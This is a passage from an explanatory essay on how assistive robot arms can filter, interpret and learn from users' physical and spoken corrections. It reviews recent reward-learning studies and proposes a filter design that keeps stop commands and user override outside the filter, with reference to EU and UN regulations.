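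For an arm that carries a cup by itself, the nearest equivalent would be to go slack and let the woman guide it for the rest of the trip. She could then at least keep the cup away from her body today, and the arm could learn from a full path instead of one shove.

### Asking about features on a list

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a collaborating robot stop and ask. An assistive arm could do the same, but knowing what to ask is difficult. A low β̂ shows that something is wrong but not which feature is involved, and an open question is useful only if the robot can use the answer.

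*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses demonstrations to work out what the robot should ask. Suppose a person shows a robot ten times how to carry coffee across a table. She always keeps the cup upright, but sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes stays far from it. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. In the paper's version of the noisily rational model, every feature has a weight, which represents how much she cares about it, and its own β, which represents how much attention she paid to it. Her behaviour depends only on the product of the two, so the motion looks the same whichever one is zero.

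The robot calculates how much each feature's total varies across demonstrations. Features have different scales, so it compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators, some of whom cared about the feature and some of whom ignored it. It uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable set of neglected features, then names them in a request such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." Four features can form 16 sets and eight can form 256, so a language model first removes the features that seem irrelevant to the task.

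When the robot interprets the new demonstrations, it assumes the person paid close attention to the features it named and little attention to the rest. It assumes the reverse for the original demonstrations. In simulation, with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, the robot generally learned the person's preferences faster when it made targeted requests than when it asked about random features.

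The test for neglect has a gap because, as Merker and colleagues point out, a feature can also go untaught when the person has no chance to vary it in that room. For example, if a laptop always sat in the same corner, well away from the arm's usual path, the person's distance from it could vary little, and the robot might conclude that she had carefully controlled that distance.

In a test on a real Franka arm, the robot asked twelve people with moderate experience of robots for demonstrations. It asked without guidance, after showing the path it currently preferred, or after naming a feature it was unsure about. The researchers told participants which four features mattered, including distance from people, and made sure the robot always named the right one. The study therefore tested whether naming the right feature helps, but not whether the robot can identify that feature itself.

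When the feature was named, the learned behaviour improved by an average of 0.021, measured as a share of the gap between the worst and best available behaviour. It got worse by 0.018 after unguided requests and by 0.016 after people watched the robot's path. These differences were significant (p < 0.001) but small, and they depended on how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When it weighted every demonstration equally, its behaviour got worse by 0.017 after demonstrations that followed a named feature. When it applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming a feature seems to have helped largely because the robot then knew what people were paying attention to.

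Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce workload. Five people preferred the request that named the feature, five preferred to see the robot's path first, and two preferred no guidance. Some who liked seeing the path said it gave them something concrete to fix. All three kinds of request still required people to guide a heavy arm by hand.

### Questions that need only a choice

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two clips. The robot uses the same diagnosis to revise its beliefs before asking. It keeps what it learned about features that the person demonstrated well, drops what it learned about neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights close to zero. It then picks the pair of clips for which the person's choice should reduce its uncertainty most. The two clips tend to differ in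 the neglected features, since most of the remaining uncertainty is about those. A short message can also tell the person to concentrate on the neglected features.

Across 20 simulated cases, this approach did 13.0% better than standard preference learning after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. In a study with 12 people (mean age 23.8), the revised beliefs and the message each improved what the robot learned (p < 0.001 for each), and each helped more when combined with the other. The message also made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload, though people didn't significantly prefer having it. As in the earlier study, the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis.

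Physical demand is probably the most useful measure for an assistive arm. On a standard workload questionnaire, people who chose between clips rated it 3.8 on average, while the earlier group, who had guided the arm by hand after it named a feature, rated it 31.7 (p = 0.002). Overall workload was also lower, at 17.4 against 24.2, but that difference could easily be chance. Someone who works a computer with a head button could answer the questions about clips, but not in the middle of a correction, because each person answered ten per task while watching simulated clips.

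In simulations with a single neglected feature, directing attention to that feature improved the robot's behaviour over the first few questions. The behaviour then declined, because the answers no longer contained information about how the feature traded off against the others. The man at lunch might tell the robot ten times that he likes the fork to come from the side, without ever revealing how much longer he would wait for each mouthful if it did.

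Both methods start from a list of candidate features. In the tests, the list included distance from a person, the feature that the robot in the cup example lacks. If that robot's list contained only height, speed and distance from a laptop, it could ask the woman twenty well-chosen questions without asking about distance from her body.

### Tracing a feature by hand

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) let the person teach the robot something that isn't on its list. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, describe the method and build on it. For the woman with the cup, it would go like this:

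1. She moves the arm to a place where the feature is strong, such as right beside her shoulder.
2. She guides it to a place where the feature is weak, such as the far side of the table. This path is a feature trace.
3. She gives a few more traces from other starting points.
4. A neural network learns to score the robot's situation so that the score falls steadily along each trace.
5. The robot adds the score to its list of features and can learn a weight for it in the usual way.

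The fourth step trains the network using the same model as for choices between clips. Of two points on a trace, the earlier one should be chosen. If the network scores the earlier point 0.9 and the later one 0.4, the model gives the earlier point only about a 62% chance of being chosen, and training widens the gap. Because these comparisons are within each trace, the network could still score the end of one trace above the start of another. Training therefore also encourages all the starting points to have the same score, and all the end points to have the same score.

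This handles a feature nobody listed, but to teach the arm to stay away from her, the woman first has to bring it close, which is what she has been trying to prevent. Ngui and colleagues collect their traces in extended reality, where a person moves a virtual arm that can't hurt anyone. With that approach, she also wouldn't have to move the weight of a real arm, although she would still have to trace the paths.

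The network can learn only from its inputs, which in the original method are the robot's state and the positions of objects. If the robot doesn't track where the woman is, it learns from her traces to avoid a region of the room, so it would keep avoiding her empty chair after she had moved to the other side of the table.

### Moving the object instead of the arm

Traces can be as ambiguous as pushes. Dragging the robot's arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the cup beside the laptop, and the path alone doesn't show which object mattered. Ngui and colleagues therefore let people change the scene instead of the path. The robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges objects until the motion is acceptable. Since the arm's path hasn't changed, the objects the person moved must explain why the motion is now acceptable.

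One study compared the original method with three networks that take in relations between objects. In one test, the robot needed to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. None of the networks learned from traces of the arm's motion that only the laptop mattered. When the traces came from moving the laptop away, a network with hand-built measures of each object's position relative to the gripper learned something close to the right feature. The two networks that had to learn these relations marked too wide an area as off limits. The original method couldn't link the feature to the laptop because its inputs contained too little information about the scene.

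Some preferences depend on the state of an object, such as keeping away from a laptop only while carrying an open cup. For these, Ngui and colleagues added traces made with a closed cup that expressed no preference. The two networks that did badly on the previous test came close to zero error for the closed cup. The original method treated both cups alike because it had no information about whether they were open. The new networks still need someone to enter by hand that an object is open, fragile or hot, so part of the problem of listing features remains.

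The researchers made all the traces themselves and did not run a user study. It is also unclear how well the idea suits the woman with the cup, because she would have to move her own body. She could shift her chair until the path no longer bothered her, but then she would be adapting to the robot. In a virtual scene, she could move a figure of herself, if she can work the controls and the robot recognizes that the figure represents her.

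### Saying what is missing

Most people would simply tell the arm to keep away from them. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a method that turns such remarks into features. A language model receives the remark and the robot's current list of features. If the list doesn't already cover what the person meant, the model names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. Next it looks for a broader intention, so that "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" leads to a feature for electronics in general. Finally, it removes features that now seem irrelevant. The robot then learns the features' weights from demonstrations.

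In seven simulated navigation problems, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored 1.00 when the robot needed just one addition, but as low as 0.59 on the other problems. Asking the language model for a complete new list at once produced scores from 0.64 to 0.99, so splitting the job into steps made the results much more dependable.

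Twelve people, five of them new to robots, typed corrections to a simulated arm over a series of changing scenes. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both rival methods for understanding what they meant, but not for ease of use. The researchers chose the preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. They kept people away from the physical arm because some rival methods made it move erratically.

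Typing a sentence takes little effort, and it can introduce a feature that nobody thought of. But FLEX doesn't learn from the sentence how much a feature matters, so "stay *even further* away" adds nothing to "stay away", and someone still has to provide demonstrations. FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense, which, according to the paper, works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. It should handle "Keep the cup away from me" easily, but it may have more trouble with the man at lunch, who wants the fork to come from the side only when his sister is visiting.

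Removing features automatically is risky for the same reason. The language model selects the relevant features from one remark and a description of the scene, so it might drop one the person still cares about but had no reason to mention.

### Pushing and speaking together

A push shows how the path should change, and a few words can explain why. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine the two in a single update. One call to a language model picks out the features that the person's words concern. Another estimates how much each weight should change and how confident the robot should be in that estimate. In terms of costs, the new weight for each feature is

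θ′ = θ − (sv / (s + v))(Φ_new − Φ_old) + (v / (s + v))μ

Here μ is the change her words suggest and s is the robot's uncertainty about it. The value of v limits how far the weight can move, and is close to zero for features her words don't concern. If her words give no useful information about the size of the change, s is very large and the formula becomes the unfiltered rule, with v in place of α. If they are perfectly clear, s is close to zero and the weight changes by μ.

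Suppose the robot has a feature for the woman's body, and she says "keep away from me" as she pushes. Let v be 0.1 for her body and 0.001 for the table. Suppose also that her words imply raising the body weight by 0.8, with s at 0.1, and leaving the table weight unchanged.

| | Body weight | Table weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 0 | 0.2 |
| After the push alone | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| After the push and her words | 0.7 | about 0.2 |

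Her words protect the table weight no matter how badly she aims. Speech could therefore be a better safeguard than β̂ for someone with a tremor, because it doesn't depend on how efficiently they push.

QuickLAP can't create a missing feature, but it might limit the damage from not having it. If the language model classed height, speed and the laptop as irrelevant to "keep away from me", all three weights would stay almost where they were. The robot would then reach the same result as the correction filter, using her stated reason instead of her measured effort. Abi Nader and colleagues did not test whether a language model would reliably choose none of the available features when its job is to match her words to them.

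Twelve expert users tried the method with a Franka arm, which they corrected with a hand controller while speaking into a microphone. The robot learned the intended weights more accurately from both inputs than from the physical corrections alone. In a larger test, 15 non-experts corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel. Learning from both kinds of input produced lower error than learning from the wheel alone (p = 0.040) or using only the language part of the update (p = 0.015). Participants also found the combination more understandable and collaborative than the wheel alone, though not significantly easier to use.

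The non-experts' instructions were messier than the simulated users'. Many were indirect, such as "move to the right lane", and matched none of the car's features. One person told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. Another pronounced "cone" as "coin", which the language model interpreted correctly using the scene. The robot avoided being badly misled in such cases by weighing the words against the physical correction, but Abi Nader and colleagues did not systematically measure how well it handles contradictions.

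In the study with the arm, recording took about a second, transcription took one or two more, and each of the two calls to the language model took 0.4 to 1.5 seconds, for a total of roughly three to six seconds per correction. The researchers expect to bring this below a second. Until then, an arm that is too close to someone's face would have to move away first and interpret the correction afterwards.

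## Designing a filter for an assistive robot

An arm can move first and interpret the push later only if the filter controls what the robot learns and leaves its motion alone.

Experiments give some support to two parts of such a design. In the user study by Bobu and colleagues, shrinking the update reduced unintended learning when the robot lacked a feature. In their single-push experiment, β̂ was higher on average for pushes the robot could explain. Apart from the legal rules, the rest of the design is supported only by argument, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

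### Keeping motion and stopping outside the filter

The arm should give way to every push, as it did in the user study. The designer also has to program the robot explicitly to keep the bent path for the rest of the trip after the person lets go, because the planner won't do so on its own. Bobu and colleagues describe a version that multiplies the cost of a path under each possible preference by the robot's confidence in that preference, which gives priority to the parts of the task where its confidence is highest. But when confidence is equally low under every preference, this multiplies every cost by the same small number, so the lowest-cost path stays the same.

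Stop commands should skip the filter. Otherwise the robot could discount a frightened person's shove because it was so hard, or make a stop command wait while it plans a new path. Carey's small module that overrides everything else would suit this job. Any signal the person can give reliably should trigger it, such as a button press, a word, a puff of air or a push above a set force.

A false stop usually does little harm, like the one missed spoonful of yogurt in the feeding study, so the robot should stop without asking for confirmation. It shouldn't infer a preference from the stop, or start again until the person tells it to. Freezing can be unsafe, though, if the fork is in the man's mouth or a bowl of soup is tilting over his lap, so the designer has to decide how the robot can stop safely at each stage of the task.

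### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system can disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The article doesn't require a robot to learn from corrections, so a filter on learning seems compatible with it, but a filter that could block a stop command would not be.

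The article gives these powers to whoever is responsible for oversight. In a care home that could be a nurse, so a robotic arm might comply with the article even if the woman it serves cannot override it.

Whether Article 14 applies to an assistive arm is less clear. Software can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an independent safety assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. Software meant only for convenience or user assistance doesn't meet the first half of that definition. A filter that affects only how high a cup travels might therefore not count as a safety component, but one whose failure could drive a fork into someone's face probably would.

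Even for a high-risk arm, the answer depends on which product law covers it:

- If the arm is machinery, Article 14 doesn't apply directly, because the amendment moved machinery to a list of products that are exempt from most of the Act. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.
- If the arm is a medical device, Article 14 applies directly from the same date, although the Commission can limit it where medical device law already gives equal protection.

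The second route could change, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on medical devices would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws. A designer would also need to check the arm against ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, which is separate from the AI Act.

Rules for cars deal more directly with when a machine may ignore human input. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without the driver's help. The driver can take over by steering, provided the input passes a threshold of force and duration meant to prevent accidental overrides. The threshold must vary with whether the driver is attentive, which the car can judge from where the driver is looking. The manufacturer must justify its thresholds to the service that assesses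 the car.

The car may reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is causing an imminent risk of collision. The regulation defines this as a collision that the car couldn't avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². The car must record every time it reduces or suppresses the driver's input.

So the car can ignore a turn of the wheel that is too slight to look deliberate, or suppress one that is about to cause a crash. It can't hold its course just because its software can't explain why the driver is steering. That supports not letting a correction filter affect the arm's motion, although a wrong turn at 130 km/h matters more than a wrong movement by an arm holding a teacup.

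A robotic arm could use the collision rule almost unchanged. It would resist a push only when its sensors showed that the push would cause a specific injury, such as a burn from a tipped pan, and it would log each case. The force threshold is less suitable because a person with weak arms might never reach it. The United Nations regulation also requires a safeguard against switching the system off by accident, such as a double press. That makes sense for a car, because an unexpected shutdown briefly leaves nobody steering, but a robotic arm's stop button should work at the first touch.

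### Setting the threshold by cost

Bobu and colleagues leave the threshold for discarding a correction to the designer. One way to choose it is to compare what the person gains from a correct lesson with what she loses from a mistaken one. Let p be the probability that the robot can explain the correction, G the gain from learning a correction she meant, and H the harm of a mistaken lesson. If the robot dismisses the correction, nothing changes. If it learns, the person gains G with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. Learning is better on average when

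p × G > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H / (G + H)

If H = 3G, p must exceed 0.75. If G = 4H, anything above 0.2 is enough.

Both cases could arise at the same lunch table. Suppose the man has to repeat a wrongly dismissed push once, and needs three pushes to undo a mistaken lesson. Then H is 3G. Now suppose he has a button that restores the previous weights, so he can undo a mistaken lesson with one press, but his aim is poor and he usually needs four more attempts after a dismissed push. Then G is 4H. An easy way to undo lessons therefore justifies a much more lenient filter.

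The same threshold won't suit every lesson. Someone may never notice if the arm wrongly learns to pass a little farther from her body, but it could hurt her if it wrongly learns to move faster near her face. With H at 19 times G for that second lesson, the robot would need to be more than 95% sure. Even that is too weak a safeguard against serious injuries, so the designer should set a speed limit near the face that no correction can change.

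The threshold also depends on how common unexplained corrections are. With H at 3G and the even starting odds that Bobu and colleagues use, the robot should learn only if the β̂ it observes is more than three times as common among explained pushes as among unexplained ones. If nine pushes in ten concern features the robot has, it should learn unless that β̂ is at least three times as common among *unexplained* pushes. A designer who copies the even odds without checking them could therefore require a ratio nine times too high.

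β̂ alone can't supply p, because it doesn't show whether the person meant to push. Bobu and colleagues fitted their curves to pushes that people made on request, which left out accidental knocks. For the cost rule to work, p has to be the probability that a push was deliberate and also concerned a feature the robot has. If β̂ implies a 90% chance that the robot has the right feature, and there is an 80% chance that the man pushed on purpose, p is 0.72 and falls just short of 0.75.

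A robot could use an attentiveness check, like the one in cars, to help judge whether a push was intended. A camera could have detected that the man was turning to his sister when his elbow hit the arm. The robot should give such evidence only a little weight, since a person who can't turn her head may well push deliberately without looking.

### When the same push comes again

Repetition is better evidence of intent. Say a push counts as a repeat if it comes at the same part of the motion and within 37 degrees of the earlier push. In three dimensions, a push in a random direction falls that close to the first one about one time in ten. Suppose that a meant push repeats with probability 0.9 and an accidental bump with probability 0.1. Each repeat then multiplies the odds that the person means it by nine:

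| | Odds that she means it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| After the first push | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| After one repeat | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| After two repeats | 81 to 1 | about 99% |

This works even for someone with poor aim. If a tremor makes the man's deliberate pushes land within 37 degrees of each other only half the time, two repeats still raise the odds that he is pushing deliberately from even to 25 to 1, or 96%. This holds even if his β̂ is low for all three pushes.

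The calculation assumes that bumps are unrelated to each other, but some aren't. If his elbow rests where the robot's arm passes, or he tends to have a muscle spasm as he opens his mouth, accidents will repeat too. If an accidental bump that has already repeated once has a 60% chance of repeating again, the second repeat raises the odds that the contact is deliberate only from 9 to 1 to 13.5 to 1, or 93%. Even so, an accidental bump that recurs at nearly every mouthful would soon look deliberate. A designer can partly guard against this by having the robot ask before it makes a lasting change.

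Repetition shows that the person wants something, but not that the robot can represent it. When the woman pushes the arm away from her body, every repeat looks as unexplained as the first, because the robot still lacks the feature. A filter that judges each push separately could ignore her indefinitely. If the robot instead took her persistence as a reason to trust its explanation, it would end up learning about the table. It has to keep the two probabilities apart:

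| | The robot can explain the push | The robot can't explain the push |
|---|---|---|
| She probably meant it | learn from it | keep the bent path, leave the weights alone and escalate |
| It was probably an accident | wait for a repeat before learning | return to the old path |

To escalate, the robot tells her it has noticed the pattern and tries one of the methods for asking or learning a feature. Bobu and colleagues suggest asking only in collaborative work, but there is good reason for an assistive arm to ask too after two repeats.

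The robot should keep the bent path even before it is sure enough to ask. In the earlier lunch example, keeping it was worthwhile whenever the chance that the man meant his push was above 20%. That chance would already be 50% at the first push, so he wouldn't have to push three times before anything he did had a lasting effect within the meal.

The robot also has to remember pushes from one day to the next. If a woman pushes the arm away once every morning, a single trip won't reveal the pattern, but a week's record would. If the pushes then stop, the robot shouldn't treat that as proof that they were accidents, because she may have given up.

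### Calibrating to one person

The curves that turn β̂ into a probability came from other people's pushes and may fit a disabled user badly. In an earlier example, a β̂ of 0.44 gave a 20% probability that the robot could explain the push. A man with a tremor might produce 0.44 on most of his deliberate attempts to lower the cup, and even lower values when he wants something the robot can't represent. If 0.44 is twice as common among his explained pushes as among his unexplained ones, the probability becomes 67%.

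To fit curves to his pushes, the robot needs examples labelled with their purpose. A carer could ask him to push the cup lower, then to push it for a reason the robot has no feature for. Because he may not have the strength for a long session, the robot should start from other people's curves and adjust them as it collects his pushes. His strength may also vary with the time of day or his medication, so a single session when the robot is new won't be enough.

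Calibration can't help if his pushes waste the same amount of effort whatever they are about. His two curves will then coincide, and β̂ will never move the probability from its starting value. The robot would have to rely on repetition, speech or questions instead.

The designer can also change how the robot measures effort. Bobu and colleagues give every joint's torque the same weight. Suppose the robot knows that the man's hand shakes from side to side, so it gives sideways force a tenth of its usual weight. When he tried to lower the cup, the wasted sideways force had a squared size of 8, which now counts as 0.8. His β̂ for the table feature rises from 0.44 to 7 / (2 × 0.8), or about 4.4.

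The adjustment would also apply when he pushed sideways on purpose. If he shoved the cup away from his body with the same force, and it dropped slightly as the woman's did, the robot would give that push 4.4 too and learn that he wanted the cup lower. The adjustment removes false alarms but makes missed gaps more likely. Averaging the force over about a second is safer because it would leave a deliberate sideways push intact.

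For someone with limited reach, the robot should compare each push only with others he can make from where he is sitting. A carer could help him show the robot which parts of its arm he can reach and in which directions he can push. If he changes chairs, the robot needs a new record of this.

### Telling her what the robot learned, and letting her overrule it

Bobu and colleagues mention future work on showing the person what the robot has learned. A filter makes this more pressing, because she can't tell from one push whether the arm failed to detect it, misinterpreted it or deliberately left its weights unchanged. The United Nations regulation requires a car to show the driver when its lane-keeping system switches off, and in most cases to sound an alert too. It requires the car only to record suppressed input, not to show it to the driver. A record isn't enough for an assistive arm, because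 the person who needs the information is sitting beside it.

The notice should describe what will happen next. If the robot said "I'll stay further away for now, but I haven't learned this for next time", the woman would know that she may have to push again tomorrow, which she couldn't tell from "I don't understand". The robot should also announce what it has learned. If it said "lower from now on" just after the man's elbow hit it, he could reject the lesson before it affected any mouthfuls.

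Too many spoken announcements would disrupt a meal. The robot could instead play a short tone when it hasn't learned from a push, and speak only the first time this happens or when the person repeats the push. It isn't known how many of these signals people would tolerate, but a user study could measure this fairly easily.

She also needs a way to overrule the filter. A button that makes the robot learn in full from the last push works if the robot has the right feature. But in the woman's case, pressing it would raise the table weight to 0.5, the error the filter is there to prevent.

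Three separate commands would avoid this:

- "Do it like that again" saves the bent path for this task and this seat, without touching the weights.
- "You understood me" applies the full update, after the robot has named the feature that it would change.
- "Undo" restores the weights from before the last lesson.

The saved path is crude. It stops working when someone moves the table, and the robot has to check each time that the path is clear. But it would save the woman from making the same push every day, even if the robot never learned why she makes it. She should be able to give all three commands with whatever she already uses to control the arm. Each command would also give the robot a labelled example for calibration, showing whether it had judged a push correctly. These examples would overrepresent the mistakes she noticed and cared about.

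If several people use the same arm, it should keep separate weights, curves and saved paths for each. Otherwise one resident's correction changes how the arm feeds the next.

### Testing for both kinds of error

A study of such a filter has to count how often the robot dismisses a correction that it could have learned from, as well as how much it learns that nobody meant. The tests so far measured only the second directly. To measure both, the experimenters need to know the purpose of each push, and they need three kinds:

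- deliberate pushes about a feature the robot has
- deliberate pushes about a feature it lacks
- accidental contact, which they could bring about by having people reach past the arm for a glass or turn to talk to someone

Participants shouldn't know which features the robot has, since people at home won't. They should include people with tremor, weakness and limited reach. The researchers should report error rates for each person, because the average can look good even if the filter works for nine people and ignores the tenth.

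The comparison should cover at least four robots: one that learns from every push, one with the graded filter, one that discards unexplained pushes, and one that keeps the bent path but learns nothing. When a push is about a feature the robots lack, none of them can learn the right lesson, so the comparison should measure how far the wrong weights move, how many times the person has to push, and whether the robot escalates.

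Which filter wins on the other pushes can depend entirely on the costs. Suppose a test includes 80 deliberate pushes about features the robot has and 20 accidents. Each error below costs G or H, and the smaller of the two counts as 1:

| | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate pushes dismissed | 30 | 8 |
| Accidents learned from | 2 | 10 |
| Total cost if H = 3G | 36 | 38 |
| Total cost if G = 4H | 122 | 42 |

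The two filters do nearly equal harm if mistaken lessons are the worse error, but the strict filter does almost three times as much harm as the other if dismissed corrections are worse. Researchers should therefore ask participants how much each error bothers them and publish both error counts, so that others can weight the errors differently.

Designers should also decide beforehand what rate of wrongful dismissals is acceptable. If the filter dismisses none of one person's 60 deliberate pushes, its true rate of wrongful dismissal for her could still be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 pushes without a single dismissal, which is too many to collect in an afternoon in a laboratory and might take a few months at home.

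A home trial would also show whether people stop correcting the arm because it has improved or because they have given up. The researchers could ask each person weekly whether she would still like to change anything about the arm's motion, and compare her answer with the log. In the European Union, the 2026 amendment extends the AI Act's rules on testing outside the laboratory to high-risk medical devices. It also lets member states allow such tests of high-risk machinery if they first set up a framework to protect participants.
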